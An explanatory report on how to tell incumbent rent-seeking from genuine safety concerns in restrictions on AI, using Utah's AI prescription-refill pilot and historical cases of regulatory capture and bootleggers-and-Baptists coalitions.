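# Telling Incumbent Rent-Seeking from Genuine Safety Motives in Restrictions on AI

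## Incumbents, rents and the kinds of AI restriction in dispute

Rules that restrict artificial intelligence (AI) often draw support both from people who fear that AI will do harm and from people who would lose income to it, and some people belong to both groups. Early in 2026 Utah began to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the scheme, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The eight physicians and three physician assistants who signed the letter all belong to professions that currently renew prescriptions. They also complained of "financial motivations" behind the scheme. State officials denied having financial motives and refused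 to suspend the scheme, noting in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal.

Both a safety motive and an income motive are plausible here. Doctors can recognize a bad drug interaction, and they also earn money from appointments. Public Citizen, a consumer group, backed the board's call, so clinicians are not the only ones worried. But that support doesn't settle whether the rule the board was defending does more for patients or for clinicians.

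Clinicians in this position are incumbents, meaning people or firms already in a market who could lose income to a newcomer, whether an AI system or a rival AI company. Incumbents often know the most about the dangers of the work, so nobody can simply ignore them, but they also profit from a restriction.

### Why the public may need protection

*Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024), a background note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out the usual case for restricting who may sell a service. The case starts from the difficulty buyers have in judging quality. Customers can judge a haircut once it is done, but many cannot judge medical or legal work even afterwards. A patient on blood pressure tablets feels much the same whether or not anyone checked the dose before renewing the prescription. Results are a poor guide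 too, since even the best doctors lose patients and the best lawyers settle cases for reasons outside their control.

This ignorance can wreck a market. Buyers who cannot tell good work from bad will pay only for the average quality they expect. A seller who cuts corners then gets the same price at a lower cost, so corner-cutting spreads and average quality falls. Buyers learn to expect less and lower their offers, until careful sellers can no longer cover their costs.

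Bad work can also hurt people who never bought it. A company may be happy with a lax audit, while its lenders and investors lose money by relying on it. A patient may want only relief from symptoms, while people nearby need the infection cured. Giving buyers better information would not fix this, because they already have what they wanted.

The same reasoning applies whether a person or a machine does the work. But AI may change the remedy, because a regulator can test an AI system on thousands of cases before any customer uses it, which is not possible with a newly qualified doctor.

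### How the same rule creates a rent

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what is needed to keep someone supplying a service. The rents that matter here exist because a rule keeps competitors out.

In an imaginary town, fifteen people renew prescriptions. Each can handle 100 renewals a month, and none will do one for less than $25. Competition keeps the price at $25. The town then requires a licence, which five of them don't have. The other ten can handle only 1,000 renewals a month, so the price rises to $40, at which only 1,000 patients still want one.

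| | Anyone may sell | Only licence-holders may sell |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 15 | 10 |
| Renewals per month | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Price | $25 | $40 |
| Sellers' total rent per month | $0 | $15,000 |

The ten licence-holders now collect $15 more than they need on each renewal, or $1,500 a month apiece, all of it paid by the patients who still buy. Another 500 patients, who would have paid between $25 and $40, go without. If their valuations are spread evenly over that range, they lose $7.50 each on average, or $3,750 in total, which nobody receives. The rule therefore costs patients $18,750 a month and earns the licence-holders $15,000.

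Whether this is a bad rule depends on how much harm the five people it shut out would have caused. Suppose one in every 250 of their renewals led to a hospital admission that a licence-holder would have prevented, at a cost of $10,000 each time. They handled 500 renewals a month, so the licence prevents two admissions and saves $20,000 a month, slightly more than it costs. It is then a protective rule, because the public gains more from reduced harm than it loses in price, access and choice. If the error rate were one in 500 instead, the saving would drop to $10,000 and the licence would mainly move money from patients to the ten sellers. That would make it a rent-extracting rule, whatever its backers believe. The ten sellers earn the same $15,000 in both cases, so an observer can't tell which kind of rule this is from the existence of a rent alone.

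The sum still leaves out any medical harm to the 500 patients who go without. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year from not taking their medication, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. His company sells AI prescription refills, so someone without a stake in them needs to check the figures, but the calculation should still include the harm to patients who go without.

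When the excluded seller is an AI system, the public can lose a good deal more than the incumbents gain. Suppose the system does the job equally well for $5 and can handle any number of renewals. Each of the 1,000 patients who pay $40 then overpays by $35. Only $15 of that is rent. The other $20 pays for a clinician's time on work that a machine could have done.

### Rent-seeking and capture

Rent-seeking means spending effort or money to obtain or keep a rent through government. Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, traced the idea to economists who argued that regulated firms use regulation to run a cartel with the state's help, contrary to the older view that regulation serves consumers. Some of them, including Richard Posner, asked whether competition for a rent might use up all of it. In the imaginary town, the ten sellers could spend their entire rent of $15,000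 a month on lawyers and lobbyists, which would not renew any prescriptions, and still be no worse off than without the licence.

The patients are unlikely to fight back, because each seller has $1,500 a month at stake and each patient has at most $15. The OECD note describes political advantages that a profession has and consumers lack. A profession is small and well organised, cares about one issue, and can supply lawmakers with expert information. Membership is often compulsory, so nobody can enjoy the benefits of lobbying without paying a share. Regulatory capture occurs when the interests that a law or regulator affects steer it away from the public interest. People who hold this view of the professions mostly blame incentives, not corruption, since a captured regulator may be staffed entirely by honest people who have only heard one side.

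Boards whose members come from the trade they oversee are the obvious place to look for regulatory capture, but their powers vary. Utah's medical board is only advisory, so it could ask the state to stop the Doctronic scheme but could not order it to do so.

In this report, "rent extraction" means that incumbents gain at the public's expense. Fred McChesney, a law professor, used the phrase in an older sense, for politicians who gain at an industry's expense by threatening it with a costly rule and then accepting contributions to leave it alone. As Sidak recounts, McChesney found that American drug companies lost market value while the Clinton administration's health plan was pending and did not recover it when the plan failed.

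### Licences and reserved tasks

Governments control entry to an occupation in three main ways, which differ greatly in strictness. A licence is permission that a person must have before doing the work. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who have met a standard may use the protected title. Registration requires people to be on a list but doesn't test their skill. According to the OECD, state licensing laws covered less than 5% of American jobs in the early 1950s and 25% by the early 2010s.

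The choice affects the size of the rent. If the imaginary town had chosen certification, the five sellers would have stayed in business, and patients who valued the title could have paid extra for it. Certification would help buyers who cannot judge quality, but it would do little for the investors who rely on a bad audit, so the case for a licence is stronger there.

A profession's scope of practice is the set of tasks that the law reserves for its licence-holders. For example, it determines which treatments only a dentist may give and which a dental hygienist may also give. Performing a reserved task without a licence is an offence called unauthorized practice. Some barriers restrict who does the work without making it an offence, such as an insurer's refusal to pay unless a licensed specialist did it.

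Scope of practice is often the first obstacle for an AI company, and it is harder to overcome than for a human outsider, who can study, pass the examinations and join the profession. Software can enter only if a legislature or regulator creates another route. Utah has done this temporarily with a regulatory sandbox, in which a government waives named rules for a supervised trial.

Many of these rules are older than the technology. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that such a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. McChesney's *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987) observed that new technology can make an existing rule valuable to groups that previously gained nothing from it. A profession may therefore be shielded from AI by a law it never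 lobbied for, in which case any rent-seeking starts when someone proposes to change that law.

### Two kinds of incumbent

The incumbents in disputes over AI come in two kinds, and they want different things.

AI may replace work done by licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and therapists, and by unlicensed workers, such as actors and writers. They gain most from rules that keep AI out of their work or that make AI companies pay them.

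Established AI companies are also incumbents, because newer AI companies may undercut them. The most prominent are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They would benefit from a rule that admits AI on terms they can meet and their rivals cannot, whereas a ban on AI in medicine would earn them nothing. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" when a company gains from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. Suppose a law requires every AI company to spend $5 million a year on audits. That is 0.5% of sales for a company with annual sales of $1 billion, but 50% for a start-up with sales of $10 million. If the start-up closes, the large company may gain more than the $5 million it pays.

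A firm can be both a newcomer and an incumbent. Doctronic is new to medicine, but its agreement with Utah covers only one company and one product, so the next AI company must negotiate its own exemption and find its own malpractice cover. This barrier, which could have given Doctronic a comfortable head start, looks fairly low in practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists two other companies with agreements for refills and two more with agreements covering acne treatment and physical therapy.

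### The restrictions in dispute

Six kinds of restriction come up repeatedly. Each has a safety or fairness argument behind it, and each can pay somebody.

- A ban on a task leaves it to humans, usually licensed ones. It prevents every error that the AI system would have made and every benefit it would have brought. Incumbents keep the whole market, so this is where the rent can be largest.

- Compulsory human review lets the AI system do the work but requires a qualified person to approve it. In Utah's acne trial, two independent physicians must at first approve each prescription. Review catches mistakes and produces evidence about how often the system is wrong. It also guarantees paid work for the reviewers and sets a floor under the price, because the service cannot cost less than the time of the person who checks it. Utah plans to reduce the checking as results come in. A law that required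 it forever would need a better excuse.

- Liability decides who pays when an AI system causes harm. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind a prescribing system bears the responsibility that a signing doctor would. Of the six kinds this one has perhaps the closest tie to safety, since a company that does no harm should owe little. The rent can come in through the insurance: Utah requires companies in its trials to carry malpractice cover for AI or to insure themselves, and a large firm will find either easier than a small one.

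- Disclosure rules require a business to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Utah has required this in regulated occupations since a 2024 act. Disclosure is cheap and leaves the choice with the customer, so it protects incumbents only as far as customers prefer a human once they know.

- Consent and payment rights require an AI company to get permission from, or pay, the people whose work, voice or likeness it uses. A Utah law of 2026 lets people act against anyone who uses AI to make intimate or private images of them without consent, and it is hard to see much of an incumbent's income in that. A right to payment for songs used to train a music model is another matter. Moving money to the incumbent is the purpose of the rule, and its supporters defend it as fair payment for something taken.

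- Duties on developers apply to the companies that build AI models, whatever customers later do with them. A law might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report accidents, or obtain a licence before training or release. The feared harms often fall on third parties, which is the situation where buyers' own caution helps least. The incumbents best placed to profit are other AI companies, and much of that profit depends on whether the duties reach small developers or only the largest.

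## Motive, effect and justification are three different questions

Anyone judging a restriction on AI can ask why its backers want it, why lawmakers adopted it, and whether it does more good than harm. People often answer one of these questions and believe they have answered all three. For example, if a newspaper reports that the state dental association wrote a bill, many readers will conclude that the bill harms dental health.

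A rule can be good even if its backers are selfish. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco, and Congress gave the agency that power in 2009. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the political scientist Philip Wallach says the lobbying is easy to explain as an attempt to make life hard for upstart competitors. He may well be right. But if FDA oversight prevents enough smoking deaths to outweigh the harm to smokers from higher prices and less choice, it is a protective rule, whatever Philip Morris's motive was.

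Sincere people can also back a bad rule. Suppose the campaign for a licence in the imaginary town came from a retired nurse whose brother died after a careless renewal, and who would earn nothing from the rule. If the five excluded sellers had the lower of the two error rates, the licence would still cost the public more than it saved. She and the ten sellers would form what the economist Bruce Yandle called a "bootleggers and Baptists" alliance.

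Lawmakers may have their own reasons for adopting a policy that an industry wants. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, was following its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development. Christopher Carrigan, whose research Wallach describes, found broad public support for putting energy production first. Oil companies wanted that policy too, and some of the agency's officials had taken gifts and even bribes from the companies they regulated, so the case looks like capture. Support from the industry and the public doesn't show whether the policy was wise.

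### From "they lobbied for it" to "repeal it"

A common argument against restrictions runs all these questions together:

1. Incumbents gain from the rule.
2. They lobbied for it.
3. Therefore the rule is rent-seeking.
4. Therefore the government should repeal it.

Incumbents usually do gain from a restriction, but that shows very little about its motive or justification. A fire code, for example, enriches the makers of fire doors. The introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cites a warning from the economist Roger Noll that every regulation shifts income from somebody to somebody else, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

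The claim that lobbying took place needs its own evidence, which critics sometimes don't provide. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which kept potential rivals of the existing stations off the air. Scholars long treated the decision as a classic case of regulatory capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record, and Moss and Carpenter, in the book's *Conclusion*, put the evidence for capture at "essentially zero". Radio engineers had worried about interference, manufacturers about making existing sets obsolete, and amateurs about losing their own frequencies. The broadcasters disagreed among themselves, and according to Wallach some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

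A company's silence about a rule is also weak evidence of its motives. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that they now liked the rule because the expense kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could equally have lasted because the public supported it, or because changing anything in American government is difficult.

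Even solid proof of lobbying doesn't establish rent-seeking, since a doctor may lobby for the sake of patients, income or both. Rent-seeking is also something people do rather than a property of a rule, which might have passed without their help.

The last of the four steps, to repeal, is the worst. Suppose the ten licence-holders in the imaginary town care only about money. Repeal would still leave the public $1,250 a month worse off if the sellers they shut out had the higher error rate.

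The argument is still useful for identifying people with a reason to exaggerate the danger, so lawmakers should get evidence from other sources too. It also gives them a reason to check whether the rule restricts more than the danger justifies. If it does, they can often narrow the rule instead of abolishing it.

### Where the suspicion comes from

Public-interest theory is the older account of why governments regulate. On this view lawmakers step in because a market has failed, and a rule that harms the public is an accident or a lapse.

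George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued the reverse in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its benefit. Industries want to use the state's power to compel people, which no company has. They could ask for subsidies, but those attract newcomers who then want a share, so an industry with enough political strength will prefer control over who may enter. It will also want the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine, and a profession facing AI is in much the same position.

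Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But a legislature that cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the finding about roads fits both theories.

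Stigler's results on occupational licensing were much weaker. For 11 occupations, he asked whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it had more members or if more of them lived in large cities. Over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and the two factors together explained between 1% and 33% of the variation in licensing dates. He admitted that the results were "not robust". Even strong results would have shown only that well-organized occupations get their licences sooner, not whether patients and clients were better off.

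In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman made Stigler's theory more believable by assuming that politicians want support from consumers as well as producers. Letting the price rise wins support from producers and loses it among consumers, so a politician stops at the point where another dollar would lose as much support as it gained. That price usually lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so the industry gets something, but seldom everything it asked for. In the imaginary town, the council might license twelve sellers instead of ten, which would bring the price down from $40 to $34.

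Fifty years after Stigler published his thesis, Peltzman called it overstated. In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he separates the creation of a regulation from its later design and operation. Industries fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal, and the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s. Once the agencies existed, the same industries usually played a prominent part in their work. So a rule's origin is a poor guide to whom it serves ten years later, and an AI company that fights a testing law today may come to defend it.

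### What a finding of capture requires

Stigler thought that researchers should deduce the purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this and ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things. Applied to a state that bans AI prescription refills, their standard would require the accuser to:

- give an account of which rule would serve the public best, stated clearly enough that others could prove it wrong
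- show that the actual rule departs from this in a direction that favours doctors
- show that doctors deliberately pushed for the departure, and that their efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive alone does not prove capture, and neither does a damning letter. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Writers have quoted Olney ever since as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss note, the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected it.

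This standard is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it. The Board was created in 1938 and by 1971 had not let any new trunk airline start up. Even in that case, they find the proof of the industry's part "elusive". A standard that the Board only narrowly fails to meet will miss many captured regulators. They accept that risk because they believe false accusations of capture are currently the more common mistake.

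They also point out that an industry can capture a regulator to weaken rules. They call this corrosive capture and think it has been more common in recent decades. Anyone who suspects clinicians of defending a restriction for money should be just as suspicious of the AI company that wants the state to waive it.

If capture exists, its size matters. Capture is weak if the rule does less good than it could but is still better than no rule, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it entirely. Suppose a well-drawn rule would prevent $20,000 of harm a month and cost the public $12,000, for a net gain of $8,000. Lobbyists then persuade the legislature to add a requirement that costs another $5,000 a month and makes nobody safer. The net gain falls to $3,000, so the capture is weak and repeal would be a mistake. If the addition cost $10,000 instead, the public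 would lose $2,000 a month and the capture would be strong. Repeal would then help, but deleting only the addition would help much more.

All of this depends on knowing what the public interest is. In *Corralling Capture*, Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom objects that virtually any policy can pass for a public-interest one, so a charge of capture rests on a guess about what regulators would otherwise have done. He also finds hardly any solid evidence for the classic kind of capture, and notes that large, loosely organized groups often beat concentrated ones. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests using the statute's intent as the standard. That could work when an agency strays from its instructions, but not when the complaint is that a profession wrote the statute.

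Wallach's criticism is more political. He argues that accusing an agency of capture lets the accuser avoid showing why a policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy starts to look like a tool of special interests. He concedes that the accusation can do some good. In the 1970s, capture theories supported by a lot of shoddy evidence helped deregulate air travel, trucking and long-distance calls, and Wallach sees a consensus that the public benefited. A reform can therefore be right even when the case for it is poor, which is another reason to argue about costs and harms directly.

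### What an interested party's support is worth

Motives still matter as evidence, because most lawmakers cannot measure a danger themselves and have to rely partly on who is worried about it. The more likely a supporter would have been to say the same thing if the danger were not real, the less weight lawmakers should give that supporter's word.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI prescription refills are seriously dangerous, and then learns that a medical association supports a ban. Because the association's members would lose work to AI whether or not the danger is real, the legislator guesses that it would support a ban 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 200, and the association supports a ban in 190 of them. It also supports a ban in 720 of the other 800. The danger is therefore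 real in 190 of the 910 situations where the association supports a ban, or 21%, so learning of its support raises the legislator's estimate by only one percentage point.

Now suppose the support comes from a company that expects to make money from AI refills. It would rarely back a ban without a good reason. It might do so 30% of the time if the danger were real and 3% of the time if not. That gives 60 situations with a real danger and 24 without, so the legislator's estimate rises to 71%.

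| What the legislator learns | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance of this if it is not | New estimate (was 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medical association backs a ban | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| The medical association declines to back a ban | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| A company that would profit from AI refills backs a ban | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| The company backs a rule that would hurt its rivals more | 30% | 25% | 23% |

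These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The ratio between the two chances matters because it multiplies the odds. The company's ratio is 10, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4. The association's ratio is barely above 1.

A position is against interest if someone supports a rule that would cost them money or opposes one that would pay them. Such a position is useful evidence only if it really is against interest. If Wallach is right about the competitors, Philip Morris's support for regulating its own product belongs in the bottom row of the table, even though it seemed to be against interest. Supporters with no money at stake fall in between. Public Citizen sells no refills, so its backing for the Utah medical board should count for more than another medical association's would. How much more depends on how often it calls for restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

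The calculation covers only the fact of the association's support. If the association produces records of an AI system renewing a drug for patients with failing kidneys, the legislator can have someone check whether they are accurate. The legislator can then use the association's interest as a guide to what might be missing. The association may report twelve bad renewals without mentioning how many renewals the system handled, or how often doctors make the same mistake. Interest can also affect the drafting, for example when a bill about dangerous drugs requires a doctor to approve every refill, including the harmless ones.

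### Sincere belief and income

Many doctors would find this insulting because they believe AI refills are dangerous, and most of them are probably sincere. But their sincerity doesn't change the 21%. If they would have sincerely believed the same about a safe system, their belief is weak evidence about whether this one is safe.

Income can influence what people believe without anyone lying. James Kwak, a law professor, uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, defer to their status or know them. The economist Luigi Zingales argues something similar about academic economists, who may hope for seats on company boards and who need data that only companies have. A clinician who could lose appointments is presumably under at least as much pressure as these regulators and economists.

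A shared bias also means that extra signatures add little evidence. Eleven clinicians signed the Utah board's letter. If each signature were independent evidence of the association's kind, with a 95% chance under one kind and 90% under the other, eleven would raise the legislator's estimate from 20% to 31%. But the same training and source of income influence all eleven clinicians, so the true figure is closer to the 21% that one signature would justify. The letter's arguments deserve an answer however many people signed it.

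Wallach dislikes talk of cultural capture because it lets people dismiss opponents as unconsciously corrupt. This is a real danger, and the best guard against it is to treat both sides alike. The founders of an AI company are probably sincere too, and their income depends on believing that the product is safe.

### When lobbying supplies information

Regulators should still listen to interested parties. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, shows that regulators in complicated fields may need information that only the industry has. Their decisions can then favour the industry even when they are trying to serve the public.

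Laurence Tai's *Regulatory capture and quality* (2016) models the trade-off mathematically. In the model, an interest group can spend money on an official in two ways. Pure rent-seeking only pulls the official's preferences towards the group. The other kind of spending also does this, but it produces information that makes a policy's effects less uncertain and the resulting rule better. The group pays for information partly because it hopes to win the official over.

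If nobody could influence the official, that incentive would be gone and the information might never appear. So in Tai's model, a legislature generally does better with an official whom a group can influence, provided the influence comes with useful information. It also does better if the official starts out more hostile to the group than the legislature is, to allow for the group's influence. Tai compares two Securities and Exchange Commission rules to illustrate the logic, but the comparison doesn't test it.

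For AI refills, the model implies that it is better to have an official who starts out sceptical of the doctors but would change course for a good study of the system's errors, because a medical association then has a reason to pay for the study. If buying the official a few good dinners would work just as well, the association will probably do that instead.

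## Coalitions of moral campaigners and people who profit

The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which fits the retired nurse and the ten licence-holders, comes from the American South, where many places used to ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptist churches campaigned for the bans because they thought drinking was evil, especially on the Lord's Day. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because every legal bar and liquor store had to close. Yandle's colleague Richard McKenzie recalls, in a tribute in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (Boudreaux and Meiners, 2020), that people in the Georgia of Yandle's youth commonly talked about bootleggers supporting the churches' campaigns.

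Yandle built a theory on this after joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how he expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. To his surprise, companies were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of an expensive rule.

His explanation was that each group brings something the other lacks. The campaigners give the public a respectable reason for the rule and watch for violations afterwards, so the people who profit don't have to. The people who profit bring money and keep lobbying over details long after most campaigners have lost interest.

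A politician can please both groups with a single law, and loses less support for passing it if there is a moral case for it. In Peltzman's account, the council in the imaginary town might stop at twelve licences for fear of losing patients' support. If the nurse persuades patients that the higher price buys safety, fewer of them will blame the council, so the council can go down to ten licences. This works even if she doesn't know that the ten sellers are paying for the councillors' campaigns.

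Regulators have their own reasons to go along with these coalitions. Yandle assumed that they try to minimize their own costs rather than the public's. A simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong, even if it is an expensive way to solve the problem.

### From unspoken common interest to open coordination

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (Yandle and Smith, 2014), a later book on the theory, describes four forms of coalition. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) lists them as covert, noncooperative, cooperative and coordinated.

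In the covert form, businesses make the moral argument themselves. American corn growers did something like this in 1998, when Congress was considering ending a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn. As Yandle recounts in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), they celebrated Earth Day by advertising ethanol's benefits for the climate, and the subsidy survived.

Noncooperative groups want the same rule but pursue it separately. Smith and Yandle don't claim that preachers and bootleggers held meetings.

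Cooperation begins when the business helps the campaigners, usually with money. Art Carden's review of the book for the Independent Institute mentions Walmart, which made a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and signed a joint letter with it during the debate over President Obama's health insurance law. The law was likely to raise costs for Walmart's rivals.

In the coordinated form, a politician puts the coalition together. The Affordable Care Act is the main example in Smith's *How the Affordable Care Act Empowers HHS to Cartelize the Health Care Industry* (2015). In 2009 the White House brought in drug companies, insurers, doctors, unions and consumer groups, partly so that they would not fight the bill as they had fought the Clinton plan. Insurers wanted a law that made everyone buy insurance, and they wanted no government insurer competing with them. They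 got both, but failed to block another provision that cost them money.

The form of the coalition affects how much a campaigner's support counts as evidence. A church that opposed Sunday drinking before any bootlegger took an interest would have done so anyway. If a think tank takes up an issue after a large donation, a lawmaker should ask whether it would have taken the same position without the money.

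These coalitions can also lose. In late nineteenth-century London, the Salvation Army hurt the pubs by urging people to give up drink, and it drew worshippers away from Methodist chapels. Brewers and Methodists tried to stop its street meetings. *The Times* defended the Salvation Army's freedom of speech, and the organization survived.

### What profit-minded allies want in the text

Yandle's theory predicts what rules will look like as well as who will support them, because the people who profit care about details that campaigners may not notice. Bootleggers, for example, wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but a ban on drinking it would have ruined them.

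In pollution law, Yandle expects profit-minded allies to favour rules that name a particular technology, set stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, or exempt existing plants altogether. He expects them to dislike performance standards, which limit the harm and let each firm find the cheapest way to comply, and to dislike taxes even more.

In a hypothetical example, an old power plant and a planned new one would each emit 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. Either plant could halve its emissions by spending $2 million a year on cleaner coal, or cut them by 90% by spending $10 million a year on a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust gas.

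| Rule | Old plant pays per year | New plant pays per year | Combined emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $500 a ton | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | 10,000 tons |
| Limit of 5,000 tons per plant | $2 million | $2 million | 10,000 tons |
| Scrubber required on new plants only | $0 | $10 million | 11,000 tons |

The scrubber rule is the worst of the three for the public. The clean-up costs $10 million, compared with $4 million under the tax, not counting the tax payments that go to the government, and the air is slightly dirtier. But the old plant's owner pays nothing and may never face the new competitor. The seller of dirty coal also benefits, because neither plant has a reason to buy cleaner coal.

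A restriction with none of these features can still make money for somebody. In the early 1990s the government put more than five million acres of federal forest off limits to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl, and timber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its profits in one quarter were 81% higher than a year earlier.

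The form of a rule can also have an innocent explanation. A reader commenting on a post at Econlib (2014) suggested that governments may restrict the sale of alcohol instead of its consumption because of enforcement costs, since police can check whether a shop is open much more easily than whether someone is drinking at home. In Yandle's own account, regulators would like simple, uniform rules even if no bootlegger existed, which makes it even harder to infer motives from a rule's form.

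### The scrubber mandate of 1977

The real scrubber rule worked much like the one in the table. When Congress wrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, it exempted old plants from the standards for new ones, expecting companies to add pollution controls when they expanded or rebuilt. At first, a new coal plant could meet its limit by fitting a scrubber or by burning low-sulfur coal, much of which came from the West. Amendments in 1977 required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur no matter which coal they burned, which in practice meant fitting a scrubber.

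A utility that must buy a scrubber anyway has little reason to pay to ship coal across the country. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal therefore gained, while electricity customers and Western miners lost. According to Yandle, the Eastern producers celebrated the law along with most environmental groups.

The law's effect on air quality is harder to determine. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in 1980 that the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rule for new plants would cost tens of billions of dollars and leave some of the most populous areas with worse pollution than if the agency had never adopted it. In *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), Lowell Smith and Russell Randle replied that the two had mostly criticized a 1978 draft. They pointed out that the final rule let plants burning low-sulfur coal remove a smaller share of the sulfur, using a cheaper type of scrubber.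 The EPA projected that national emissions in 1995 would be 14% lower than under the previous standard, but only 3% lower in the industrial Midwest. Smith and Randle were not neutral, since both had worked on policy at the EPA and Smith had managed one of its studies of the rule. Their correction still matters because many retellings leave it out.

The larger failure was that utilities kept old plants running for decades longer than Congress had expected, because a new plant needed equipment that could cost $100 million and an old one did not. Issues in Science and Technology's *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* describes how these old plants came to produce a large share of the country's air pollution. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke estimate that the plants' emissions caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, according to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*. The 1970 exemption for old plants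 is mostly to blame, but the scrubber rule made that exemption more valuable.

In 1990, Congress instead capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants, eventually including nearly all the old ones, and gave the owners permits they could trade. A plant able to cut emissions cheaply could sell spare permits to one that wasn't. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that emissions fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. The programme cost 15% to 90% less than conventional rules would have. Its annual benefits, almost all from better human health, were $59 billion to $116 billion, against costs of at most $2 billion.

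Incumbents benefited from this law too. Utilities received their permits free, and provisions that encouraged scrubbers helped high-sulfur coal producers. But the cap fixed total sulfur emissions, so giving permits to one company instead of another didn't add to the pollution.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and spent most of the next decade opposing restrictions. Then in 1986 it called for international limits.

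In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Governments later tightened the treaty to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996.

DuPont stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs because it could sell substitutes at several times the price. It also feared that the United States would act alone and leave foreign competitors free to sell CFCs. But scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so a responsible company might also have supported restrictions. DuPont's motives are still disputed, though nobody had to settle that question because scientists could measure the ozone.

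The American rules benefited existing producers, as Yandle would expect. The EPA gave existing CFC makers free production quotas based on their 1986 output. As the quotas shrank, prices would rise and the companies would profit from the increase. Congress responded with a tax on the chemicals, starting in 1990, which took back much of this rent.

The treaty worked. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. A United Nations scientific panel projected in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

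### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

By the time Philip Morris asked for regulation, campaigners against smoking had good reason to distrust the industry's help. Morriss (2008), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists*, describes how cigarette companies obtained a ban on their own television and radio advertising from 1971. The ban saved them the cost of this advertising, which had been $200 million in 1969, and made it much harder to launch a new brand. It also ended the free anti-smoking announcements that broadcasters had to carry alongside cigarette advertisements. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 5.7% between 1967 and 1970, but returned to its 1967 level by 1973 before a slower decline began.

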